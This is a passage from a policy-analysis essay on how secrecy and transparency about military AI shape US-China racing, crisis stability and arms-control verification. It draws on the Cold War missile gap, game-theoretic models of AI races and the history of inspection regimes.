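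Governments have no such devices, and DiGiovanni and Clifton present the result as an upper limit on cooperation that today's technology cannot reach. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that the method requires players to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the underlying difficulty as one party being unable to promise credibly that it will not exploit information after receiving it. For example, a general who has been shown the location of a weak point will still know it if relations deteriorate.

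The condition is unnecessary if Country 2 can prove its strength without revealing the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that this may be difficult for AI, because a neural network may have no cleanly separated parts. A state that handed over the weights to prove one ability would also hand over all the others.

Diplomats can approximate conditional disclosure by exchanging less valuable information in small steps and stopping if the other side stops. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the US-China dialogue include a modest exchange of technical practices but not negotiate over access to American models. Neither side would lose much if the other took the information and gave nothing back, so the exchange would reveal little about either side's intentions.

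### Claude Mythos Preview as a signal

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model with obvious military value and withheld it from the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company gave access to eleven named partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It also reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

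Some of the evidence was specific enough to impress a foreign specialist. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

Anthropic, not the US government, made this disclosure. The company told the newsletter Platformer that it had briefed senior officials beforehand on the model's offensive and defensive abilities, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. But it was in open conflict with the Pentagon at the time. It also had a commercial reason to look capable, and said it wanted to give defenders time to repair their software. The capability would not have stayed secret for long, because OpenAI was already finishing a similar model, according to Axios' *Anthropic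 holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

Withholding the model was weak evidence of its strength, since a company with an unimpressive model would lose few sales by withholding it. It was better evidence of restraint, because other tests had already shown that the model was valuable. But even that evidence was ambiguous to Chinese officials, because Anthropic had kept the model from criminals and the general public while giving it to leading American companies, and its announcement said that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI.

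Several reports connect Mythos with the return of US-China talks. A Reuters story in Republic World, *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*, cites analysts who said the model had increased the pressure on both governments to engage before their leaders met in Beijing in May. It also notes that China had no early access to the model. A week before the summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cited concerns about Mythos as a reason to begin a new dialogue. The timing fits, but these are the judgments of commentators, not of the decision-makers, and nobody knows whether the two leaders would have discussed AI without the model.

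Chinese concern persisted after the summit. In August, The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* reported that Chinese officials privately feared the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, publicly named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure. By showing what Mythos could do, Anthropic had given Beijing a reason to take American silence about the model's military use more seriously.

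The disclosure may have helped start talks without creating much trust. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, said China had used earlier AI meetings mainly to gather information about the United States, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). She would judge China's seriousness by whether it sent technical experts. China Books Review's *Before parity* doubts that a credible conversation about controlling AI is possible until Beijing has comparable capabilities. If that is right, revealing a large lead gives a rival a stronger reason to catch up before agreeing to any limits.

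Distrust of the company also affects how people in China interpret its statements. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely shared blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI available openly and cheaply. One researcher's post is weak evidence of what officials think, but readers who share his views would probably see the restricted release as an attempt to keep the technology under American control.

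Anthropic's announcement also left out the facts that matter most to Chinese military planners. It described what the model could do in the company's own tests, but not whether American agencies had used it against foreign networks or how they might have modified it. The NSA has reportedly used the model, but the results are secret. Chinese officials would learn almost nothing from the agency's refusal to discuss them, because it would refuse whether the model had performed well or badly.

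## How uncertainty about a rival's AI affects racing and crises

A common argument against military secrecy is that a state will arm against the worst it can imagine if it cannot see what its rival has. The usual historical example is the "missile gap", the American belief between 1957 and 1961 that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in nuclear-armed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

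### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful ICBM test, and that autumn the Soviet Union launched the first two satellites. American analysts had little other evidence. Soviet rules kept foreigners out of most of the country, as Bird and Bird describe in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly boasted that his country had begun mass-producing ICBMs. The CIA's analysts accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history the agency has since declassified.

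Some evidence pointed the other way. An expert panel had expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more tests by July 1959, but they had carried out only 15 by late August. The panel concluded that this was not a crash programme, and the intelligence agencies agreed. The agencies still predicted hundreds of missiles because they assumed that the Soviets would deploy large numbers of the model they kept testing. But Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better design.

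The declassified estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers compare with the real numbers as follows:

| Date | Estimate of February 1960 | Air Force dissent, February 1960 | Estimate of June 1961 | Estimate of September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | None given | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

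Even the low end of the first forecast for mid-1961 was 35 times the true figure.

The agencies argued over how to interpret the lack of evidence. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 possible launch sites and confirmed only the test range. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence. Nobody could refute this because American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. The flights ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down one of the planes. Parkinson and Potter note that the dissents in that year's estimate supported the short-term interests of each armed service.

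Satellites largely settled the argument. The first usable film came back in August 1960, and photographs from June and July 1961 identified two ICBM complexes. The sites closely resembled installations at the test range, so analysts knew what to look for, and they could also rule out many places they had suspected. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, reported that the great missile programme hardly existed. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records that the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers in September. The agencies had good coverage of only a little more than half of the most likely deployment areas, and the Air Force still believed there were about 50 launchers.

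By then the United States had reacted to the Soviet successes of 1957 by starting or accelerating about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, according to Bird and Bird. It had 40 ICBMs to the Soviet Union's four in 1961, and more than 1,000 by 1965, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

The missile gap is good evidence that secrecy can start a build-up, but weaker evidence that openness would stop one. The United States deployed most of those 1,000 missiles after learning that it was ahead. Programmes already under way had budgets and supporters, and the Soviet force was now growing too. A later American estimate, also released by the State Department, put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. Khrushchev's boasts also make it hard to isolate the effect of secrecy, because a Soviet government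 that had hidden its missiles and said nothing might have caused less alarm.

### Planning for the worst case

The missile analysts' best guess was badly wrong, but uncertainty can drive an arms race even when the best guess is right. Suppose a rival's true capability is 40, and a planner's estimate is also 40, with normally distributed error. A cautious planner prepares for the 90th percentile, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the estimate and which the rival has only a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. If the standard deviation is 5, the planner prepares for a level of about 46, but if it is 20, the greater uncertainty alone raises that level to about 66.

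The rival's planners do the same, and each side then sees the other's higher level and revises its own plan. If both match the full upper estimate every time, the race has no end. After three rounds they are at about 59 with the small uncertainty and 117 with the large one. More realistically, each side matches only a share b of the amount by which its upper estimate of the other exceeds 40. The race then settles at

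x = 40 + 1.28σ × b / (1 − b),

where σ is the standard deviation.

| Share that each side matches | Final level if σ = 5 | Final level if σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 46 | 66 |
| Four-fifths | 66 | 143 |
| All | No limit | No limit |

Both sides would have been content at 40 if they had known the truth. The same uncertainty caused by secrecy does much more damage between governments that try to match every gain than between those that react less strongly.

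The choice of percentile is partly political. An armed service that wants a larger budget has a reason to plan for the 99th percentile instead of the 90th, and secrecy makes it hard for anyone to show that this is excessive.

For AI, the level could be the number of chips in military use or a model's skill at hacking. Satellites can help to estimate only the number of chips.

The calculation leaves out accidents and assumes that a state always responds to a stronger rival by building more. In a race to develop a dangerous technology, a state can also respond by taking fewer precautions, in which case better information can increase the danger.

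### When more information raises the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the work, so the team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

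A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. In the first, the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. In the second, each knows only its own, as in a race between secret programmes. In the third, every capability is public. For two teams with e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

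| Maximum capability μ | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners, so danger decreases down each column. But in the last two rows, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy.

To see why, take μ = 2 and suppose that the stronger team has a capability of 1.8 and the weaker one 1.6. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team thinks it will probably win and chooses a safety level of 0.9, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team has nothing to lose by dropping all precautions, which gives it a score of 1.6. The stronger team has to match that score to win, so it cuts its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

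If the weaker team's capability is 0.7 instead, publicity has the opposite effect. The stronger team now wins even with full precautions, so it takes them all, and the chance of disaster falls from 10 per cent to zero. The average result depends on how often the two teams are close in capability.

Under the paper's formulas, information can raise or lower the danger, although the summary states only that it raises it. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if all capabilities are public. The safest case is the one in which teams do not know even their own capabilities, but that is of little use to a government whose laboratories have already told it what they can do.

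Emery-Xu and colleagues changed one important assumption. In the earlier model the highest score always wins, while in theirs luck also matters. If the two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, and 98 per cent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

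Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if m is high. In the main example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the switch comes at m = 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 per cent of the time. Below that, openness is safer because two states that know they are level gain less from cutting corners as luck becomes more important, and both quickly become more careful. Under secrecy, a weak state assumes it is behind and keeps taking risks.

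Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a version in which the losing state can run dangerous tests of its own, which raises the risk. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care. This version may suit military AI better than a race with one winner, since the United States and China are already putting models on military networks.

They illustrate the theory with four historical cases. The missile gap represents secrecy when a state thinks it is far behind, and the space race after Sputnik represents openness between close rivals. South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race, represents secrecy between close rivals. The many states that have stayed out of the nuclear arms race under the Non-Proliferation Treaty represent openness about a large gap. The cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it,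 and each had other causes. The missile gap also concerns how many weapons the United States built, whereas the model concerns how carefully states handle a dangerous technology.

### The assumptions that decide the result

Publicity increases danger in these models mainly when the race is close, and neither Washington nor Beijing can be sure how close the race in classified AI is. Even a large gap might not calm the weaker side. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that a moderately hostile or not very capable laggard will use a risky technology only if it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a larger gap increases the risk if enmity is high. A state that believes defeat would be intolerable may gamble because it is far behind. If Chinese leaders saw defeat that way, proof of a large American lead would make them less careful.

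How bad it is to lose therefore matters as much as who is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents this with a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0, where coming first brings no benefit, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Governments in the model can pause, or race at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The paper's subtitle suggests that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. Uncertainty about the technology can discourage racing, because a front-runner confident of winning has more reason to race than one that might lose.

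Most military uses of AI seem to offer limited advantages. A better system for planning supplies or reading satellite images gives a lead that a rival can reduce a year later. A model that could permanently disable a rival's nuclear forces, or rapidly improve itself, would make the race much closer to winner-takes-all. Governments that expect such a model will behave as if the race were decisive, even if they are wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can itself increase the danger.

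The models also assume that safety slows progress. Long tests before deployment do slow it, as do limits on what an agent may do without approval. The assumption is less true of work that makes a model reliable, since officers have little use for a system that reports targets that do not exist. If precautions did not slow progress at all, no team would gain by dropping them, and knowledge of a rival's capability would not affect safety.

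### Preventive war

In a crisis, a state may also attack before its rival becomes too strong. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that a large shift in power need not lead to war if the investment behind it is visible. A state has no reason to begin a project if it knows its rival would see it and attack. If the investment is hidden, the state may hope to finish the weapon before its rival finds out, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence of a project.

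An example with invented numbers shows how a state that has built nothing can become a target. Suppose the first state loses 100 points if the second completes a decisive weapon, but can prevent this with an attack that loses it only 30. The second state gains 20 points from having the weapon, and building it uses up 5. If the first state can see whether the second is building the weapon, it attacks only if the second builds, so the second does not build and there is peace.

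Now suppose the first state can see nothing. It cannot settle on never attacking, because the second state would then always build, or on always attacking, because the second state would then never build and there would be nothing to prevent. The two strategies balance when the second state builds 30 per cent of the time and the first attacks 75 per cent of the time, so 70 per cent of the first state's attacks hit a rival that has built nothing. If attacking reduces the first state's payoff by only 10, the share of mistaken attacks rises to 90 per cent. War is this frequent because of the invented numbers, but in general a state needs less evidence before attacking when an attack would harm it less.

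An attack on an AI programme would be worthwhile only if it worked. A missile can destroy a data centre, but a government that has kept copies of the model's weights elsewhere can run the model on other chips. A preventive attack is therefore most tempting during training, before there is a finished model to copy. Weak evidence about a rival's AI project is also a problem for a government that threatens to sabotage it.

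*Peaceful Uncertainty* reaches a more hopeful conclusion about uncertainty over future shifts in power. Most theories of preventive war assume that states know how power will shift, but in this model they have to estimate it from past and present capabilities. War is then less likely than the standard theories predict, because a government that is unsure whether its rival's advantage will ever arrive has less reason to fight now.

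A state may not know whether its rival is secretly training a powerful AI model, or how much military power such a model would bring. Inspections could reduce the first uncertainty, but the second would remain even if both programmes were completely open. This second uncertainty probably restrains governments at present.

### Misreading an AI-assisted operation

A state can also misjudge what a rival's AI is doing at a given moment. Suppose Chinese analysts find an intruder in a power grid's computers. From experience, they believe 5 per cent of such intrusions are preparations for an attack and the rest are espionage. This intruder has entered hundreds of systems at once, which in the past happened in 80 per cent of preparations for an attack but only 10 per cent of espionage cases. The analysts should then raise their estimated probability of an attack from 5 to about 30 per cent.

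But suppose American spies have started using AI agents, which break into many systems at once in 60 per cent of ordinary espionage operations. The correct estimate would then be about 7 per cent. The analysts have reasoned well from outdated experience, but they cannot know their experience is outdated because the American programme is secret.

The United States could correct the mistake by describing how its AI agents usually behave, but that would also help China detect them. A narrower promise, such as keeping AI agents out of nuclear command systems, would reveal less. If China then found an agent there, that would be a clear warning, although a malfunction might have put it there.

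### Secrets that rivals keep for each other

Secrecy sometimes helps rivals keep a conflict small. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) reports that by early 1952 American intelligence had concluded that a "de facto air war" was under way, involving as many as 30,000 Russians. The US government did not reveal this.

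In *Secret Wars*, the political scientist Austin Carson explains such behaviour by a shared fear of escalation. If Washington had announced that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, voters and politicians might have demanded a wider war. By fighting in secret, Moscow also signalled that it cared enough to intervene but wanted to keep the war limited. Carson examined interventions in wars from Spain in the 1930s to Afghanistan in the 1980s. His theory correctly explained both the outcome and the process in 12 of 16 cases, according to a review in Goddard (2020), *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*.

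In the same collection, reviewer John Schuessler asked why domestic hawks would have so much influence if everyone agreed that escalation would be disastrous. Another reviewer, Dan Reiter, pointed out that records of secret operations are patchy and that only fairly small interventions can stay secret. China, for example, could not have rescued North Korea with a force small enough to hide.

American intelligence knew about the Soviet pilots, and the secret was kept from the public, so Carson's cases do not show that leaving a rival ignorant is safe. If Chinese officials found an American AI agent in a government network, they could similarly complain in private and avoid a public demand for retaliation. But they would first have to know whose agent it was and roughly what it was for.

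Keeping quiet may also be harder now. Winter-Levy notes that commercial satellites, smartphones and private investigators expose many operations that governments would once have hidden. A security company that finds an AI agent in a customer's network may publish its discovery before either government has decided how to respond. Reiter adds that governments rely on conventions, such as calling soldiers "volunteers", to signal that an intervention is limited. No comparable convention exists for AI agents.

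### Capability, safeguards and intentions

States can share information about how strong their AI is, how they keep it safe and what they intend to do with it. Sharing information about capability reduces worst-case planning and can deter hidden projects, but it may encourage closely matched, hostile rivals to cut corners. It is most useful when a rival greatly overestimates a state's programme, as in 1960, but that state may not want to correct the mistake because doing so would reveal its weakness.

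The case for sharing safety methods is stronger. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a technique that halves the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety has the same effect as doubling μ. For two teams that start with e = 1 and μ = 1, this cuts the chance of disaster from 67 per cent to 33 per cent if capabilities are private, and to 42 per cent if they are public. Sharing methods therefore helps whether or not the rivals know each other's strength. The main exception is a method that also makes the AI more capable, since a rival could use it to catch up and make the race closer.

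Revealing how carefully a state actually applies its safeguards is riskier. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a democracy racing against an autocracy that cuts corners will choose less safety. News that a rival has skipped its tests could have the same effect. But restraint may be impossible without such information. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing companies. When the danger is high compared with the profits, each company prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the companies cannot properly monitor each other, each holds out in the hope that the others will stop first. The same would apply to two governments that were both willing to pause, so information about conduct is most useful as part of an agreement that sets out what each side will do if the other complies.

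Reassurance about intentions would also help, if the rival believed it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 67 per cent to 56 per cent under secrecy and to 42 per cent under openness. Openness therefore reduces the risk more when rivals are less hostile.

Intentions are the hardest of these to prove. In January 1960 the US defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because intelligence estimates were now based on what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. The change made the estimates more accurate, but senators distrusted it, with some reason, since a government can change its mind. Even then, the Soviet Union would have needed years to build hundreds of launchers. A military that already has the chips and the model weights could change how it uses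 its AI much faster, so even a sincere statement about that use could soon be out of date.

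## Why inspections that reassure a rival also expose secrets

A state that doubts what a rival says about its weapons can ask to inspect them. Inspections could remove much of the guesswork behind arms races, but governments seldom agree to them, or to arms limits of any kind. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is the other information inspectors would gain while checking a state's claims.

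### Enough access, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation for the lack of agreements, that states fear secret cheating, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its honesty can open its factories and bases, which costs very little compared with an arms race. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, they would notice cheating at once and their government could respond, so neither side would have to trust the other.

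To explain why states refuse arms control agreements, Coe and Vaynman model two states, one of which may arm while the other watches. An agreement must be transparent enough that the watching state would probably detect cheating. It must also keep the host secure, so inspectors must not learn so much that their government would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

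If the watching state can see enough with its own satellites and spies, the two states can sign an agreement without inspections, and the host gives away nothing new. Otherwise they need inspections, and an agreement is possible only if some level of access reassures the watching state without exposing too much about the host. In the model, two states can always reach an agreement if inspections reveal nothing of military use, however much either could gain by cheating. The underlying problem is that the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example of the army with a weak point.

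How much access inspectors need depends partly on the weapon. They need more for weapons that are small, quick to build or similar to civilian products. A ban on nuclear weapons also requires closer inspection than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs would change the balance of power more under a ban.

How much harm an inspection does depends on what else is at the site. Inspectors can check a ban on producing nuclear explosive material by visiting a few large plants. To check a ban on turning that material into bombs, they might have to visit many military bases, where they could learn a great deal about other weapons.

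### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, the host opens a share τ of a site to inspectors, whose chance of catching a breach is also τ. Cheating brings the host a gain of 3, and being caught brings a loss of 10. The expected loss from cheating is therefore 10τ, which cancels the gain if the host opens at least 30% of the site (τ ≥ 0.3).

The agreement is worth 4 to the host, while opening the whole site would expose secrets worth 10. Partial access at level τ exposes secrets worth 10τ, so the host will accept a τ of at most 0.4. Any level between 0.3 and 0.4 satisfies both sides.

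Now suppose the military runs classified work on the same machines, which doubles the harm to the host from full access to 20. The host will then accept an access level of at most 0.2, but its rival still needs 0.3. The agreement fails even if the host does not intend to cheat.

In general, an agreement is possible when

gain from cheating / penalty ≤ value of the agreement / cost of full access.

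| Case | Least access that deters cheating | Most access the host accepts | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial work only | 0.30 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Classified work on the same machines | 0.30 | 0.20 | No |
| Classified work, but satellites alone catch 15% of breaches | 0.18 | 0.20 | Barely |
| Classified work, but being caught costs 20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Yes |

A rival's own intelligence or a heavier penalty can therefore make up for limited access. The example ignores that some parts of a site reveal more than others. It also bases the upper limit only on harm to the host, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's full model the limit also comes from the inspecting state's temptation to exploit what it has seen.

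### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspections until the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also protected him, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors who searched either would have learned how to reach him at a time when the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to such sites, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

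Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. These ships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Talks on armies and air forces failed. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and France insisted on inspections, which Britain opposed. The British Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", a shortage that was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know about it.

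American and Soviet negotiators had the same difficulty during the Cold War, and most of their agreements covered weapons that satellites could monitor. An exception was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles carried on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals objected more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength.

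The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. The documents are good evidence that officials worried about what inspectors would see, but weaker evidence that they would have reached an agreement without that worry. Coe and Vaynman argue that sufficiently thorough inspections of Iraq were feasible because the Iraq Survey Group later carried them out. But that group worked after the invasion, when Saddam's government could no longer refuse.

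### Hostile aims, weak enforcement and domestic politics

Some critics think the obstacle to arms control is political and that better inspections would not remove it. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order, which the United States wants to preserve. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, make a similar argument about AI. They expect China to sign an agreement to slow the United States, and then to cheat. They also consider compliance almost impossible to verify, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory".

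In Coe and Vaynman's model, even a state that wants to overturn the existing order can reach an agreement with its rival, because with close enough monitoring it would not gain by cheating. A War on the Rocks analysis of past agreements also found that states can reach them when relations are tense.

Dodge and Hochberg make a stronger point about enforcement. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, but lacked the political will to stop it. In the worked example, if the penalty for being caught is only 2, cheating is worthwhile even when inspectors see the whole site.

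Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic opposition to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hardliners are such an obstacle only because inspections strict enough to satisfy them would expose too many secrets for either side to accept. This claim is hard to test because opponents of an agreement can always demand stricter inspections.

### Missile silos, biotechnology and data centres

Vaynman later revised part of the argument. The two superpowers failed to agree on a ballistic missile freeze in 1964, but in the 1970s they limited these missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe argue that a change in the rockets also mattered. American intelligence could already identify the main Soviet space-launch sites in 1962, but the Soviet military used the same boosters and launch facilities for its missiles.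 By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had become larger and still used well-known launch pads.

Vaynman and Volpe developed this into a general theory with two variables. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, which depends on how the technology looks, how it is developed and deployed, and how fast a state can convert it from one use to the other. The second is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. If it has many uses, inspectors can learn about much more than the weapon they came to check.

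Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies. Agreement is most likely when military use is easy to recognise and the technology has few uses. It is least likely in what they call the "dead zone", where military use is hard to recognise and the technology is widely used. Nuclear power falls between these extremes. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also make material for bombs, so inspectors need close access, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft.

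| Technology | Can a rival recognise military use? | How deeply is it embedded? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos since about 1970 | Yes | Few uses | Treaties with several kinds of monitoring |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | Rarely | Few military uses, many civilian ones | A ban on weapons without a verification protocol |
| AI data centres | The building is visible, but its use is not | Many civilian uses and growing military ones | No agreement |

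Biotechnology also shows the limits of the theory, whose two variables describe well how difficult an agreement is but do not determine whether states reach one. The same equipment can be used for vaccine production and weapons work, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme despite the ban. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology the same ratings as biotechnology, yet states agreed on intrusive inspections for chemical weapons.

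The study covered only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, so it did not rate AI. Vaynman and Volpe predict in their conclusion that AI will fall into the dead zone. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, although a rival could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

Daley (2026) is somewhat more hopeful in *Proving the Negative* because the clusters that train frontier models are hard to hide. He places them between missile silos and biotechnology in this respect.

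A cluster shared by commercial and military users combines most of these difficulties. Suppose an agreement limits the size of training runs. To check a cluster, inspectors may want records of how many chips it contains, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. Those records could also show how quickly the country can mobilise computing power for a war, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support intelligence work. They might also reveal how a leading laboratory trains its models. If the host removes the military jobs from the records, inspectors will find a gap and have no way to tell whether the missing work was intelligence analysis or a prohibited training run.

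*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations. In the worked example, this would reduce the harm from full access from 20 back to 10. The United States already runs some of its classified models in isolated clouds, so the separation partly exists. But if inspectors may enter only the commercial sites, the military ones become the obvious place to hide a training run.

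The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar gap. It allowed thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend the compromise, arguing that Iran might have found a stricter deal too dangerous and that imperfect monitoring can be enough.

### Three inspections or seven

How much monitoring is enough depends partly on politics. Around 1960, American and Soviet negotiators discussed a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have needed to visit some of the doubtful sites.

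In August 1960 the Soviet Union responded to an American suggestion of 20 inspections a year by proposing three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted inspections again in a letter to President Kennedy in December 1962, but Moscow would allow no more than two or three, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. In February 1963 the United States reduced its demand to seven.

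Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections were necessary. *Towards a Test Ban*, a contemporary article in The Harvard Crimson, observed that both sides had already conceded the main point. By asking for only seven inspections, Washington had tacitly admitted that a few would do, and by offering three, Moscow had admitted that some might be necessary.

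Science could not settle how many inspections were needed, because the answer depended partly on how much a cheat would lose if caught, which seismologists could not measure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 50 doubtful tremors a year, five of which are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would catch at least one test 28 per cent of the time, and seven would do so 55 per cent of the time. If cheating brings a gain of 3 and being caught a loss of 10, as in the earlier example, the chance of detection must be at least 30 per cent to deter cheating. Three inspections would then be just too few, but they would be enough if the loss were 11.

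Opponents of a ban could also exploit real scientific doubts. A state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was. Daley describes how opponents stressed the assumptions that most favoured cheating, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be.

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would allow no inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. The three governments instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. As the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections. The superpowers could therefore continue testing underground, where cheating would have been hardest to detect.

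In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) accepts that perfect verification of AI is impossible and proposes making cheating detectable enough, and damaging enough to the cheater, that compliance becomes rational. This aim is sensible, but Washington and Beijing would still have to agree on what counts as enough. For instance, they might have to decide the smallest undeclared training run that inspectors must be able to find, and how quickly they must find it.

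### When better analysis makes inspection harder

New technology does not necessarily make agreement easier. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) distinguishes between tools a state can use from outside and tools that need the host's permission. Better satellites help because they reduce the need for inspections. A better sensor inside a factory helps only if the host can be sure what the sensor records. A camera with a fixed, low resolution might satisfy the host, but the inspecting state may have to explain how its equipment works to prove the limit is real.

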